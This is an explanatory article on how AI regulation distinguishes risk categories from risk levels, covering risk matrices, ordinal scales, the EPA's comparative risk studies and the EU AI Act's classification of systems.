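# Risk Categories and Risk Levels in AI Regulation

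## What is the difference between a risk category and a risk level?

A risk category is a group of AI dangers of the same type, such as fraud, discrimination or infrastructure failure. A risk level, which some laws call a tier, is a danger's place on a scale from low to high, based on how much it matters. Categories are not ranked, so a regulator who assigns a danger to one states what kind of thing may go wrong but not how much it matters.

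In addition to deciding how to sort, a government has to decide who does the assessing and how to share the findings. It can give the assessments to one office or leave them to each department in its own field. A welfare department could use what a health department learned from studying a chatbot, provided both mean the same thing by "harm" and by "high risk". All three decisions depend on a handful of words that even official texts use loosely.

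### Hazard, harm and risk

The words are older than AI and come from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A frayed cable is a hazard, and so is a computer program that unfairly picks benefit claimants for investigation. Harm is the damage that follows. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a frayed cable poses a greater risk in a nursery than in a locked cupboard, even though the hazard is the same.

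The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk for AI in almost the same words. So does the EU's AI Act, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Risk levels*.

ISO/IEC break probability into exposure to the hazard, the chance that something then goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For a telephone scam with a cloned voice, these are how many people get the call, how many believe it, and how often a bank stops the transfer in time. A regulator can lower the risk at any of these points without requiring changes to the voice-cloning software.

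Definitions of harm differ more than definitions of risk. ISO/IEC define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An assessor using this definition would find no harm to classify when a family loses its housing support through a program's error, unless somebody fell ill as a result. The lexicon published in 2021 by OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, also counts economic and social damage, and can include the failure to deliver a benefit. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the AI Act, includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. For AI, the definition has to cover injury, lost money and violated rights.

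### Three ways to sort by type

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, notes that existing frameworks sort AI risks into categories by their cause, the kind of harm they lead to, and the context in which people use the systems.

Four hazards show how much the results can differ. The first two, which are illustrations, are a benefits screener that flags claimants from some ethnic groups more often than others in the same circumstances, and an electricity grid controller that fails to balance supply and demand during a cold spell. The other two are a voice clone used by a fraudster, and a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) that helps a novice make a pathogen.

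| Hazard | Cause | Kind of harm | Field of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased benefits screener | Malfunction | Violated right, lost money | Welfare |
| Failing grid controller | Malfunction | Injury, property damage, lost money | Energy |
| Voice-clone fraud | Malicious use | Lost money | Banking, telephony, others |
| Model that helps a novice make a pathogen | Malicious use | Illness and death | None in particular |

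The entries under "cause" follow Bengio and colleagues, who divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from changes in how people and institutions behave. This puts the fraudster and the would-be poisoner in the same group, which helps anyone designing a defence, because both would try to get round it. The screener and the grid controller need testing and maintenance instead, because nobody is trying to get round their safeguards. But grouping risks by cause does not show the difference in severity between a theft from one bank account and a possible epidemic.

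The screener also doesn't fit its group well. The program has malfunctioned if the welfare office wanted fair decisions. But if the office trained it on years of past decisions and it reproduces them, it works as its builders intended, and the fault lies in the data or in the people who chose that data.

Sorting by kind of harm produces different pairs. The grid failure now belongs with the pathogen, since both can injure or kill, and the screener belongs with the voice clone, since both leave people short of money. A regulator who wants to know who is harmed, and what would count as a remedy, should sort this way. However, this sorting doesn't record how the harm came about. A claimant who loses £500 to a government program and a pensioner who loses £500 to a criminal are both listed under "lost money", although the claimant has a complaint against the state and the pensioner needs the police.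 A single hazard can also belong to more than one group, as when a long power cut injures some people, spoils the stock of others and shuts factories.

Sorting risks by field of use is practical because most governments already have a department for each field. The energy regulator knows grids, and the welfare ministry knows benefit law. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach, listing eight sensitive areas of use. But sorting by field can separate cases that involve the same technique, such as voice cloning. The World Internet Conference cites fraudsters who used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and get people to pay fees or install malicious software. It also cites the FBI, which since April 2025 has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. A government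 that sorts by field would file the first case under consumer technology and the second under government security, and might never compare them. A general-purpose model has no single field, so the pathogen case doesn't clearly belong to any field until somebody assigns it to one.

Working lists of AI risks often mix the three bases. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to merge the many lists published by other researchers. They ended up with two separate taxonomies (lists of categories with definitions), one by cause and one by domain, because broad causes and narrower hazards would not map onto each other. Even the list by domain includes both "malicious actors", which is a cause, and "socioeconomic and environmental harms", which is a kind of damage. The World Internet Conference proposes five groups that are supposed to be based on impact, but the pathogen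 case could go under crime, as access to dangerous knowledge, or under catastrophe, as the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to the survey, single incidents often involve several groups. Such lists can still be useful, but two agencies can both sort risks "by type" and produce lists that do not match.

### Levels and thresholds

To assign a hazard a risk level, an assessor has to combine its severity and probability. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with grades of severity along one side, grades of probability along the other, and a risk level in each box. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 paper, uses one for AI systems and notes that such matrices are common in fields that demand high reliability.

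Suppose a regulator grades severity as minor, serious or catastrophic and likelihood as rare, occasional or frequent. It rates a risk as high if the harm is catastrophic, or serious and frequent; medium if the harm is serious and occasional, or minor and frequent; and low otherwise. Voice-clone fraud is serious for its victims and frequent, so it is rated high. The grid failure and the pathogen are catastrophic, so they are also rated high, even if they are rare. The screener is rated medium if its errors are serious and occasional.

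This ordering gives a minister a reason to deal with three of these before the fourth, which a list of types could not. It doesn't show what to do about them, since "high" covers a crime wave, an engineering fault and a biological danger. The levels also depend on choices that are easy to miss. If the regulator rates rare catastrophes "medium" instead, the grid and the pathogen drop to the screener's level, though the dangers themselves haven't changed. If an assessor reasons that a biased program is biased in every decision it makes, its errors count as frequent and the screener moves up to "high".

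Even calling the pathogen case "rare" is a guess. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who want to build biological weapons. Those results justify caution, but they don't establish a probability. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) objects to the whole risk-based approach on these grounds, arguing that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate how likely or how severe the bad outcome is, so "deep uncertainty" is a more accurate term than "risk". The objection seems right for the pathogen case and much weaker for fraud, where banks and police can count cases.

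Risk levels matter in law because legal duties depend on them. A threshold is the point on a scale at which a duty begins. Bengio and colleagues allow it to be a number or a description, as long as crossing it triggers a specific action. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Canada. A federal project that automates decisions about people must be assessed with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers determine its level, from I to IV. Level I requires basic documentation, while the requirements at Level IV include outside peer review and a human who can override the system in real time.

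A category cannot have a threshold in this sense, because belonging to it is not a matter of degree. A law can still impose duties on a system because it belongs to a category. For example, it can impose the same duties on every system that screens benefit claims, however good or bad the particular system is.

No measurement settles where a threshold should lie. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, going by the current values of society. Fry takes from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin a list of five tasks that any risk-based regulator has to perform, and deciding what level is tolerable comes before the assessment itself. (The others are to define who or what is at risk, to categorise the risks, and to tie the results to institutions and money.)

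### Order and distance

Most risk scales rank "high" above "medium" without defining how much higher it is. The psychologist Stevens explained why in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales into four types that scientists still use. A nominal scale only names things, as the numbers on football shirts do. An ordinal scale only puts them in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps mean equal differences, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, has a true zero, so "twice as heavy" makes sense.

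Risk categories are nominal because they have no order. A scale such as "low, medium, high" is ordinal, because its values are ranked but the distances between them are not defined. On cardinal scales, which include interval and ratio scales, those distances have a meaning. Examples of cardinal measures are the money lost to fraud and the number of people a power cut injures.

An ordinal scale remains ordinal when its levels are written as numbers, so arithmetic on those numbers can mislead without anyone noticing. Say an agency grades incidents from 1 to 4. System A has three incidents, all at grade 3. System B has two at grade 2 and one at grade 4. The averages are 3 and about 2.7, so A looks worse. But the grades show only order, so the agency could just as well have labelled its top grade 10. B's average would then be about 4.7, and B would look worse, though the incidents are the same.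 The median, or middle value, avoids this problem: it is 3 for A and 2 for B under either labelling. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results and asked only for caution. That is reasonable where the steps between grades are roughly equal, but not on a scale that runs from a nuisance call to an epidemic.

Multiplying ordinal ratings is also a problem. In radiotherapy, safety teams often rate a possible failure on three ordinal scales and multiply the ratings into one score. PTCOG (2026), a body for specialists in particle-beam cancer treatment, warns that statements like "twice the risk" are not formally valid when based on such scores.

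Risk levels can be used legitimately even when only their order is known. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) proposes a scheme for grading the answers of medical chatbots. A grader checks each answer for six types of risky language and gives each type a severity from 0 to 5. The overall grade is the highest severity, not the sum, and a separate count records how many types are present. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for measuring AI harms, uses ordinal severity by default because the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may be impossible to measure. The proposal still needs to rank all these harms in a single order, so somebody has to decide whether a wrongful refusal of benefits ranks above or below the theft of a month's wages.

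### When "category" means "level"

Official texts often use the two terms interchangeably. The European Commission writes that the AI Act sorts systems into "four different risk categories" (unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or no risk), and a few lines later it refers to obligations that depend on the "level of risk". Belgium's telecommunications regulator, BIPT, describes "four categories depending on their risk levels". The German regulator calls them levels. Irigoyen and colleagues call the same four grades categories, but they also use "Risk category" as a column heading in a table of risk types such as misinformation and discrimination.

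Under Stevens's test, a scale is merely nominal if any two of its labels can be swapped without losing information. If fraud is "group 1" and discrimination is "group 2", the numbers can be swapped this way, so the groups are categories. Swapping "unacceptable" and "minimal" in the EU's scheme would ban spam filters, so those two are levels, whatever the Commission calls them.

Other terms are ambiguous in the same way. The IEC (2013) notes in its vocabulary that the French word *risque* can mean either the hazard, as in *risque d'incendie* (fire hazard), or the combination of probability and severity. "Systemic risk" is more confusing because the same officials read documents that use it in different senses. Bengio and colleagues use it for a category of harms that arise through changes in society, such as job losses. In the AI Act, it is a status that a general-purpose model can acquire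 by crossing a capability threshold.

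## Why can a single severity scale mislead?

A single severity scale puts hazards of every type in one order, so that an official can say whether a biased benefits program matters more than a power cut. The argument against relying on one has four premises:

1. AI harms differ in kind. Injury, lost money and violated rights are not different amounts of the same thing.
2. Nobody has an agreed exchange rate between them, such as how many stolen pounds are as bad as one discriminatory refusal of benefits.
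3. A single scale needs such a rate, even if nobody writes it down.
4. Different types of hazard need different remedies, often from different agencies, and a level does not show which.

If all this is true, a government that records only a risk's level makes a disputed value judgement without showing it and loses information it needs before it can act.

Few people deny that the harms differ, and those who do usually argue that all of them can be measured in money. Courts award damages for injuries and for discrimination, and governments put a monetary value on lowering the risk of death when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction. But a damages award only settles what the defendant owes, not whether the claimant would have accepted the injury for that sum. The harder problem is deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of another, and much depends on the answer.

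### One set of scores, three orders

Suppose a panel scores the benefits screener, the grid controller and the voice-clone fraud from 0 to 10 on physical harm, violated rights and economic harm. The scores are invented. The last three columns give each hazard's total with the harms weighted equally, with rights counted twice, and with economic harm counted twice.

| Hazard | Physical | Rights | Economic | Equal weights | Rights doubled | Economic doubled |
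| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits screener | 1 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 23 | 18 |
| Grid controller | 8 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Voice-clone fraud | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Each set of weights puts a different hazard first, although nobody has learned anything new about any of them.

Equal weights are also an exchange rate, since they count one point of injury the same as one point of lost money. A small change in the weights can change the ranking. The screener overtakes the grid controller once rights count for more than 1.125 times as much as the other harms, and few panels could justify their weights to within an eighth. Fraud draws level with the grid controller only when economic harm counts for two-thirds more than the other harms.

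A panel can also change the weights without intending to. If the panel splits "rights" into discrimination and the right to a fair hearing, and gives each hazard its old rights score on both, the totals are the same as when it doubled the weight on rights.

The panel could rank the hazards by their worst scores instead of their totals. The screener and the fraud would then tie at 9, and the grid controller, which came first under equal weights, would come last with 8. The panel would no longer need a rate for trading points between types of harm, but it would still be assuming that a 9 for rights is as bad as a 9 for money.

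Two hazards can be ranked without an exchange rate if one is at least as bad as the other on every kind of harm and worse on at least one, because any positive weights then give the same order. None of these three hazards is worse than another in that way. The third premise should therefore say that a single scale requires an exchange rate unless the hazards can all be ranked this way. The best-documented attempt to rank unlike dangers suggests that they often can't be.

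### The EPA's four lists

In *Unfinished Business* (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to find out which environmental problems were the largest. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the office that produced the study, describes how it worked in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. About 75 managers and experts spent some nine months comparing 31 problem areas, such as abandoned waste sites, pesticide residues on food and contaminated drinking water. They formed separate groups for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. Each group ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They gathered what data they could and filled the large gaps with their own judgement.

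The agency kept the four lists separate. It did not rank one type of risk above another or try to add the types together. According to Morgenstern, finding a common denominator for such different problems was extremely difficult and often impossible, because nobody could say how to trade ecological quality against health or money. The difficulty arose even within a type. Morgenstern writes that even with accurate estimates of both risks, the agency would not know how to value a low risk of birth defects in future generations relative to more stomach illness today.

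The group that covered illness other than cancer had no accepted unit for comparing its effects, which ranged from mottled teeth, caused by fluoride in drinking water, to death from pesticide poisoning. The cancer group could treat all cancers as equivalent and count cases, and the welfare group could count dollars. The non-cancer group used only three levels (high, medium and low) and described its conclusions as judgement and not verifiable fact. It was still confident that the levels were meaningful, because its rough scoring suggested that risks differed by a factor of about a hundred or more from one level to the next.

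No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four. Global warming ranked high for ecology and welfare but low for health, while indoor air pollution ranked high for health but low for the other two. The two health lists also differed sometimes. Common outdoor pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide ranked 22nd for cancer but high for other illnesses, while abandoned hazardous-waste sites ranked eighth for cancer but low for other illnesses. To rank both on a single health list, someone would have had to decide how much a case of cancer counts relative to a case of lung disease.

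Using a common unit did not remove the need for judgement either. The cancer volume of EPA's *Unfinished Business* ranks indoor radon joint first with workers' exposure to chemicals. Radon had an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. The estimate for workers was only about 250 cases a year, but it covered just four substances, and workers may be exposed to more than 20,000. Some members of the group that ranked the problems objected that numbering them in order would suggest false accuracy, because they could not tell which of two neighbouring problems posed the greater risk. The group kept the numbers but also sorted the problems into five broad levels.

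The group also had to choose between two meanings of "large". A problem can be large because it causes many cases, even if each of the millions of people exposed faces only a tiny risk, or because it exposes a few people to a very high risk, even if it causes few cases. The group ranked problems mainly by total cases and added a note where individual risks were high. An AI regulator must likewise decide whether a small error in millions of benefit decisions is more serious than a ruinous error for a few hundred families.

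*Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* (Konisky, 2001) reviews more than forty similar exercises that EPA regional offices, states and local governments carried out later. Most of them assessed health, ecosystems and quality of life separately, and many then combined the three rankings into one. Konisky reports that this was difficult because the three are "largely incommensurable", meaning they lack a common measure. New Hampshire and Athens County, Ohio, ranked total risk from the start instead of making separate lists.

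A group of people can agree on a single ranking even without an agreed exchange rate, but the result depends on who is in the group. Konisky notes that experts tend to rank health risks by expected deaths and illness, while members of the public also consider factors such as whether people can control the risk and how well science understands it. The ranking also depends on how the problems are divided up. Vermont counted outdoor air pollution as one problem, while the EPA had counted it as three.

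Richard Minard, who directed Vermont's project, described the states' experience in the magazine Resources in 1996. Early supporters had hoped that "risk" would serve as a common measure, but the states found that no single measure worked, not even dollars. Washington and Colorado commissioned economic analyses, then discarded them or played them down. They had little confidence in the figures and feared that such familiar numbers would make unlike risks too easy to compare and would drive every later decision. Vermont held eleven public forums, collected more than 400 survey responses, and ended up with seven criteria for quality of life alone. One was fairness, which residents cared about deeply and participants found easy to apply. A count of deaths or dollars leaves out fairness, yet unfairness is the main complaint against a biased benefits screener.

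These projects are decades old and dealt mostly with pollution. The EPA's staff also lacked basic facts, such as how poisonous most chemicals are. Better data would have narrowed their estimates, but they would still have had to decide how many fish kills are as bad as one case of asthma. Better records of AI incidents won't settle how to compare different kinds of AI harm either.

For human rights, the objection to a common rate is one of principle. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar who designs human rights impact assessments for AI, argues in *Beyond Data* (2022) that assessors should examine the effect on each right separately. A small effect on privacy does not make up for a large one on equal treatment, so averaging the two would hide the violation. Courts do weigh rights against each other, such as a newspaper's freedom of expression against a person's privacy, but they do it case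 by case and give reasons rather than fixing a rate in advance for every system.

### Likelihood, severity and Cox's critique

Levels can mislead even when all the hazards threaten the same kind of harm, because a risk matrix loses information when it combines likelihood and severity into one level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

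Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a three-by-three grid divides each at 1/3 and 2/3. The assessor numbers the bands 1 to 3 and multiplies the two band numbers to score each hazard. Hazard A has a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34, both in the middle band, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Hazard B has a likelihood of 0.32, in the bottom band, and a severity of 0.98, in the top band, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The grid ranks A higher, but the expected loss, which is likelihood times severity, is about 0.12 for A and 0.31 for B, making B's 2.7 times as large. The ranking is wrong because A is just above the lower cutoff on both scales, while B's likelihood is just below it.

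The same grid gives identical scores to very different hazards. A hazard with likelihood and severity both at 0.01 scores 1, and so does one with both at 0.33, although the second has an expected loss about a thousand times larger. Cox calls this "range compression".

The errors get worse when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. A matrix can then do worse than picking at random, which would be right half the time. In a simpler grid with one cut on each side, at 0.5, a hazard below both cuts rates low, and a hazard above one of them rates medium. Among hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, one with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates medium, and its expected loss is 0.09. Another, with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, rates low, but its expected loss is 0.14. In every pair of these hazards with different ratings, the one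 rated low has the larger expected loss.

The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument, notes that mixtures of frequent small risks and rare large ones are quite common. AI hazards seem to be another example, ranging from voice-clone fraud to engineered pathogens.

Users of matrices also make avoidable mistakes. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells ("unacceptable") carried less risk than some yellow ones ("monitor"). It adds that no scientific method exists for choosing the ranges, and that many practitioners use the ones in their company's guidance. Better training could fix the colours, but it could not remove the subjectivity that Cox also found in severity ratings. When consequences are uncertain, the ratings depend on the user's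 interpretation, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Cox concludes only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them, not that they should abandon matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, agrees that they can give misleading ratings when the user is inexperienced or biased, or has an agenda.

Cox's criticism of risk matrices applies more to coarse levels than to a common scale. Cox can call a matrix's ranking wrong because the underlying quantities give a correct ranking to compare it with. Two frauds can be checked this way because their expected losses are both measured in pounds, and the solution is to compare those amounts directly. A fraud and a discriminatory program have no shared unit of expected loss, so nobody could check whether the matrix had ranked them correctly.

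### Remedies that do not follow from the level

A minister who sees only a "high" rating cannot tell what help to send. People harmed by the screener need someone with the power to reopen their cases, while the grid needs engineers and spare capacity.

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn classified risks by more than likelihood and damage. They also considered how uncertain each estimate is, how long the harm lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it takes to appear, how fairly it is distributed and how strongly the public reacts. They used these criteria to define six classes of risk, with names from Greek myth. "Sword of Damocles" risks, such as large dams, combine a small probability with enormous damage. With "Cyclops" risks, people know roughly how bad the damage could be but not how likely it is. "Medusa" risks frighten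 the public more than experts think the evidence justifies. Klinke and Renn matched the classes to three strategies: ordinary risk reduction based on scientific assessment, precaution where uncertainty is too great for that, and public discussion where the dispute is about values or trust.

In Klinke and Renn's scheme, a grid failure looks like a Sword of Damocles, since engineers can estimate how often controllers fail and design a backup. The pathogen is closer to a Cyclops because its likelihood is a guess, so it makes sense to find out more while restricting what the model will reveal. A single scale would label both "high" despite these differences. However, the six classes describe patterns of uncertainty and public response, not types of harm such as discrimination or fraud. Klinke and Renn therefore give a reason to sort risks before choosing a remedy, but not to prefer any particular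 list of AI categories.

The premise about remedies also supports less than it first seems to, because a severity scale does damage only when officials keep the risk level and discard the type of risk. An emergency nurse ranks patients by urgency on a single scale, then sends one to a surgeon and another to a heart specialist. The ranking doesn't mislead anybody, because the notes go with the patient. Some remedies also suit nearly every hazard. Whatever an AI system does, its maker can test it before release, keep records, report accidents and name a responsible person. Officials can reasonably use a risk level to decide how much of this to demand.

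### The case for one scale

Much of the best evidence for ranking comes from the EPA, which for years had organised its work mostly by type of hazard. It administered nine major statutes, each with its own goals, and Morgenstern writes that people there seldom compared the returns from different programmes. The agency's priorities were the sum of decisions made inside each programme. *Unfinished Business* found that the EPA was putting great effort into hazardous-waste sites and underground storage tanks, where the remaining risks were medium or low, and little into indoor radon, which tied for first place on the cancer list. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later described the same mismatch and traced part of it to the separate statutes, which left the agency little room to set priorities across all its work. A government that gives each type of AI hazard to a different department,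 and never compares them, could easily repeat this mistake.

Morgenstern points out that some of the agency's spending on low risks was not wasted, because those risks were low only after the agency had spent so much on controlling them, and they might return if it stopped. Hazardous waste was an exception, since its risks appeared low even where the agency had not spent much in the past.

EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review of the study by the agency's board of outside scientists, concluded that if a country spends limited money on lower risks at the expense of higher ones, its people face needlessly high risks. The board also thought the idea of risk gave people a common language for discussing unlike problems.

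An agency that declines to rank risks still ranks them in practice when it allocates budgets and staff. Morgenstern compared the EPA's priorities with national opinion polls and found that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched experts' estimates. The public worried most about risks such as chemical waste and least about risks such as indoor air pollution. There may be good reasons to follow the public, who might care about consent or fairness where experts count cases. But the agency had never set out and defended those reasons, and nobody had examined its order of priority.

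Ranking also lets a government keep duties in proportion, so that the maker of a spelling checker does not have to file the same documents as the maker of a grid controller. Fry criticizes risk-based regulation but explains why it appeals to governments. It became popular in Britain in the 1990s as an answer to complaints that too many rules were holding back industry. Regulators rarely have the time or money to watch everybody, and a ranking lets them concentrate on the worst risks while other firms operate more freely.

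Firms need to know which duties apply to a product before they launch it. They can learn this from a rule such as "systems at this level need an outside audit", but not from separate scores for each kind of harm followed by an official's overall judgement. Using levels this way also requires less comparison between different kinds of harm than the critics suppose. A law can put the screener and the grid controller at the same level because both should be audited, without implying that discrimination and power cuts are equally bad.

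A ranking can also be useful when money is short. Minard reports that Washington's Department of Ecology used its comparison to make budget cuts where they would do the least damage, instead of cutting everything by the same share.

This strong case shows that a government must compare unlike harms, but not that it should do so with a severity scale. Money does the most good where it removes the most harm, which may not be where the harm is greatest. Suppose one fraud costs the public £100 million a year and another costs £20 million. If £1 million of enforcement would cut the first by 1% or the second by half, it would save £1 million on the first or £10 million on the second. A government that ranked the frauds by severity would spend the money on the first. Cox likewise argues that the categories in risk matrices cannot guide an efficient use of resources. *Reducing Risk* advised the EPA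 to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, whereas *Unfinished Business* had deliberately left out how controllable each problem was. Minard warns that it is a serious mistake to treat a list of the largest risks as a list of priorities.

When a budget has to cover both fraud and discrimination, officials still need some way to weigh one against the other. They can choose the weights openly for that decision and check how much the answer depends on them. In the example with three hazards, a panel that published its scores could add that the grid controller ranks first under equal weights, but falls behind the screener if rights count for over an eighth more than the other harms, and behind the fraud if economic harm counts for over two-thirds more. That would be far more useful to a minister than the total of 15 alone. The EPA's scientific board was similarly open when it recommended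 that the agency attach as much importance to ecological risk as to human health. Many people would reject that weighting, and they can argue against it because the board stated it.

A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by using levels only within one type of risk, such as by grading frauds only against other frauds. But setting budgets requires comparing different types, which this approach doesn't allow, so some researchers have tried to keep the comparison while asking for as few numbers as possible.

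### Ranking harms from their order alone

*AI Harmonics*, the 2025 proposal that relies on ordinal severity, ranks whole categories of AI harm. It uses 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 on incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI failures and controversies. Each annotation links a category of harm, such as "physical" or "financial and business", to a group that suffered it. The researchers then ranked nine groups from lowest to highest severity: artists and content creators, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. Each category gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when more of its annotations involve groups near the top of this ranking.

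Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm follow at 0.73 each, human rights and civil liberties score 0.67, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51. The score depends on how incidents are distributed among the groups, not on how many there are. Human rights violations had the two highest counts for any single group, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, yet the category ties for sixth of nine.

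The formula treats the groups as evenly spaced, although the researchers stress that their method uses only the order of the groups and not the distances between them. It subtracts a half from the average rank of the groups harmed and divides the result by nine. A score of 0.85 means an average rank of about 8.2, between government and the general public. Like any average of ordinal grades, the formula counts the gap between artists and subjects the same as the gap between vulnerable groups and government.

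This ranking also bases severity on who is harmed, not on how badly. A user's death and a user's loss of some savings both count as harm to a user, at rank six. The researchers call their order illustrative and say that others can replace it, or rank incidents or harms instead of victims.

Small changes to the order of the groups hardly affect the ranking of categories. When neighbouring groups were swapped at random, up to five times, the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed at 0.97 or above. However, across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. Its score under the illustrative order is 0.85, almost the highest possible. Reversing that order completely would lower its score to 0.15 and put it last, while financial harm would come first with 0.49.

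Nobody is likely to defend reversing the order completely, but people could reasonably disagree about whether harm to the government should outrank harm to vulnerable groups, as it does here. Fry argues that risk-based regulation tends to reproduce existing views about whose interests matter most. A ranked list of victims can easily do this. *AI Harmonics* at least prints its list, so a reader who disagrees can change the order and recalculate. A minister who received only the final ranking would see political harm at the top and would not know that this was largely because of how someone had ordered nine groups of people.

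## Does the EU AI Act rank risks or list types of use?

The EU AI Act does both. Lawmakers ranked uses of AI by how dangerous they judged them to be, and wrote the result as lists. A company finds the rules for its system by checking whether the system matches a description on one of those lists. In most cases nobody has to estimate how likely that system is to cause harm, or how bad the harm would be.

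The usual picture of the law is a pyramid, which shows only the ranking. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official online guide, states that the law "defines 4 levels of risk". The law bans systems at the top level, unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage the risks, test the systems and document them. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Systems with minimal or no risk have almost no duties.

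Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), suggests that the pyramid image may have come from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which proposed a five-level version in 2019. The commission wanted to place each system by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could do. The Act defines risk in the same terms but mostly classifies systems by other means.

### The legal test

Article 5 lists the banned practices, which include social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. A few bans depend on consequences. For example, a system that manipulates people is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

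Among other changes to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans in July 2026 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A maker breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The possibility of misuse alone is not enough, so one image generator can be banned while another with the same abilities is not.

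A system that is not banned may still be high-risk under Article 6(1). This happens when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software in a surgical robot is an example. The 2026 regulation narrowed this rule so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

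A system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies under the annex only if it is meant for one of the particular uses listed within these areas, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets into a university. The benefits screener and the grid controller from earlier sections match entries in the annex. Voice-cloning software is not listed, although a fraudster who uses it may break the Act's ban on deceptive techniques as well as the criminal law.

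Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article gives four conditions under which this exemption applies:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
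- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability or performance at work. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

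These conditions describe tasks, so even an exemption from the high-risk level depends largely on the type of use. Gasiola reads the four conditions as examples, which would allow a company to rely on any other evidence that its system's risk is low. But the Act gives the Commission a separate power to add conditions, which suggests the list is closed.

Under Article 7, the Commission can also add uses to Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether they can opt out, how easily someone can reverse the result, and what benefits the system brings. It can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks.

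The Act most clearly needs a single severity scale when the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III. The annex covers life and health insurance pricing, for instance, but not home insurance pricing. To add home insurance, the Commission would have to compare the harm to a family priced out of cover with harms as different as an unfair exam mark and a wrongful arrest, and there is no agreed way to do that.

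### A hiring tool and a chatbot

The table compares a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs with a chatbot that answers customers' questions for a shoe shop. The last column shows the chatbot after a company has adapted it to interview applicants and score their answers.

| Step | CV-ranking tool | Shop chatbot | Interviewing chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practice? | No | No | No |
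| Safety component of a regulated product? | No | No | No |
| Use in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | No | Yes, recruitment |
| Exempt under Article 6(3)? | No, it profiles people | Does not arise | No, it profiles people |
| High-risk? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must users learn that it is a machine? | No, applicants do not talk to it | Yes | Yes |

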